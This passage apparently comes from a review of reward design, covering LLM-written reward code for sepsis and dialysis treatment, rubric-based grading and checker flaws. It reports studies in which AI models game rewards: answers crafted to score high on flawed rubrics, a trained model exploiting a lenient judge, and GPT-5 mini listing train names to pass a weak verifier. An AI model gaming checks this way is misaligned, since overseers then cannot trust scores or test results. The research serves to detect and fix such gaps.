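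The selection measures don't provide an independent check either. The prompt asks for rewards that favour healthy, recently measured and lightly treated patients, and the three correlations measure almost the same qualities, so high correlations show that the code followed the prompt. A more independent measure is how often a policy chooses the same treatment as doctors did for patients who survived. For sepsis, the rate was 27.7% for medR with GPT-4 and 27.6% for GPT-5's one-pass code. For the dialysis dose, the rates were 66% and 54%, with wide variation between runs. But a better policy might choose different treatments from the doctors, so agreement can't show that a policy improves on their decisions.

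### When a model writes the grading criteria

Training language models themselves with reinforcement learning raises the same difficulty. Programs can check answers only if the problems have known solutions or clear specifications, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. For open-ended work, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge model marks as met or not. A language model often writes the rubric too.

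*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily such rubrics reward false answers. Each task includes a question and a few documents that can't settle it, so an honest answer has to say that they can't. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 grades this answer and an honest one. The attack succeeds if Opus's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and breaks a separate list of rules about what the documents support.

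On 150 tasks, attacks succeeded against 8% of Opus 5's rubrics, 10% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 26% of GPT-5.4 mini's. On 45 harder tasks, the attacks' success rates against eleven models' rubrics ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the separate rules withstood every attack on these tasks, so sound rubrics were possible.

One task required an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents reported no trials of prevention. One of Anthropic's Sonnet models wrote a rubric that gave 20 of its 100 points for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that no trial existed. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

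The exact rates depend heavily on who checks the answers. Qin and colleagues kept one model's 45 rubrics, the attackers' answers and the grades the same, and changed only the setup of the final check. The success rate was 33%, 76% or 67%, depending on the setup. Opus 5 also served as attacker and final checker in the main test, which makes its own rate harder to interpret.

Those attacks were single attempts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a model trains on rubrics for many steps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the judge had newly marked as met and measured what share three leading models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and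 from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. A common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

A stronger judge doesn't fix a poor rubric. Even with the stronger judge, graders who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while graders without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The rubrics mostly rewarded mentioning things, which favors longer answers. This resembles reward flooding, where many small bonuses outweigh the reward for the task itself.

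*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes to look for such gaps before training starts, by simulating how a model would exploit the rubric and then repairing it.

### Checking programs have gaps too

A program avoids the judge's errors, but it may still check too little. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones travel east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The program checked only whether the rule gave the right direction for each train, so some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a general rule. GPT-5 mini did this 0 times with low reasoning effort, 32 times with medium and 84 times with high.

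Helff and colleagues fixed this flaw by renaming the trains before the check, so that a real rule would still pass but a list of train names would not. They then trained one copy of a model with the original checker and another with the new one. Only the copy trained with the original checker learned to list names.

Having a model write the missing checks is hard. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded solutions used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the program passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a case that the bug report described. When language models wrote extra tests to close such gaps, the correct fix failed 61.9% of the new tests, so using them would have penalized correct solutions. Running each test on a known correct solution exposes this problem immediately, but a reward function usually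 has no known correct answer to run it on.

### What a reader of the code can see

Researchers often cite readability as an advantage of reward code, and reading the code can reveal a wrong sign or a missing component. But the shortcut an agent will discover appears only in the agent's behaviour.

Other faults are present in the code but easy to miss without doing the arithmetic. The published medR function for sepsis scores several measurements from 0 to 1. Urine output gets the full score at 40 millilitres or more, and a comment describes the drop below that as steep. But the code works with values rescaled from a range of −3,000 to 4,400, apparently because the records contain negative entries. On the new scale, 40 becomes 0.411 and 0 becomes 0.405. A patient who produces no urine at all, a sign of kidney failure, therefore still scores

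exp(−5 × (0.411 − 0.405) ÷ 0.411) ≈ 0.94

The ivermectin rubric was even easier to read, since it was in plain English and included a note that stated the faulty reasoning. A careful reader would probably have caught the error. But Mahmoud and colleagues had 12,519 medical training questions, each with its own rubric, and few teams could read that many.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judge reward functions by reading them. Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning saw pairs of functions for the hunger-and-thirst world and chose which better matched an expert's preferences. They could also watch 12 recorded attempts that the expert had ranked. With only this information, they chose the function that trained better agents 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than guessing. Three made no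 mistakes, so reading can work for some people.

In another condition, participants also saw a score for how well each function's ranking of the attempts matched the expert's. Without ties, the score is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car. Most people would reverse those two. The four cases (a safe trip, the risky driver, a parked car and a crash) form six pairs, and the reward matches people's ranking on the other five, so the score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. Each number in the reward looks sensible by itself, and the fault appears only when someone compares whole outcomes.

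With this score, participants chose correctly 93% of the time, and 95% with an added chart of the rankings. The test favored the score, because the "expert" ranking came from the same task metric that decided which function was better. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people tuned rewards for a landing task themselves. Agents landed on the pad 63% of the time if their designers had seen the score and 20% if they hadn't, with standard errors of about 20 percentage points.

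Neither study used reward functions written by a language model, which are usually longer and probably harder to read. Comparing rankings avoids this difficulty because it needs only recorded attempts and the function's total for each. In the hunger-and-thirst world, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores based on 12 attempts closely tracked those based on 1,200, so the check takes little work for anyone who can rank a dozen attempts correctly.
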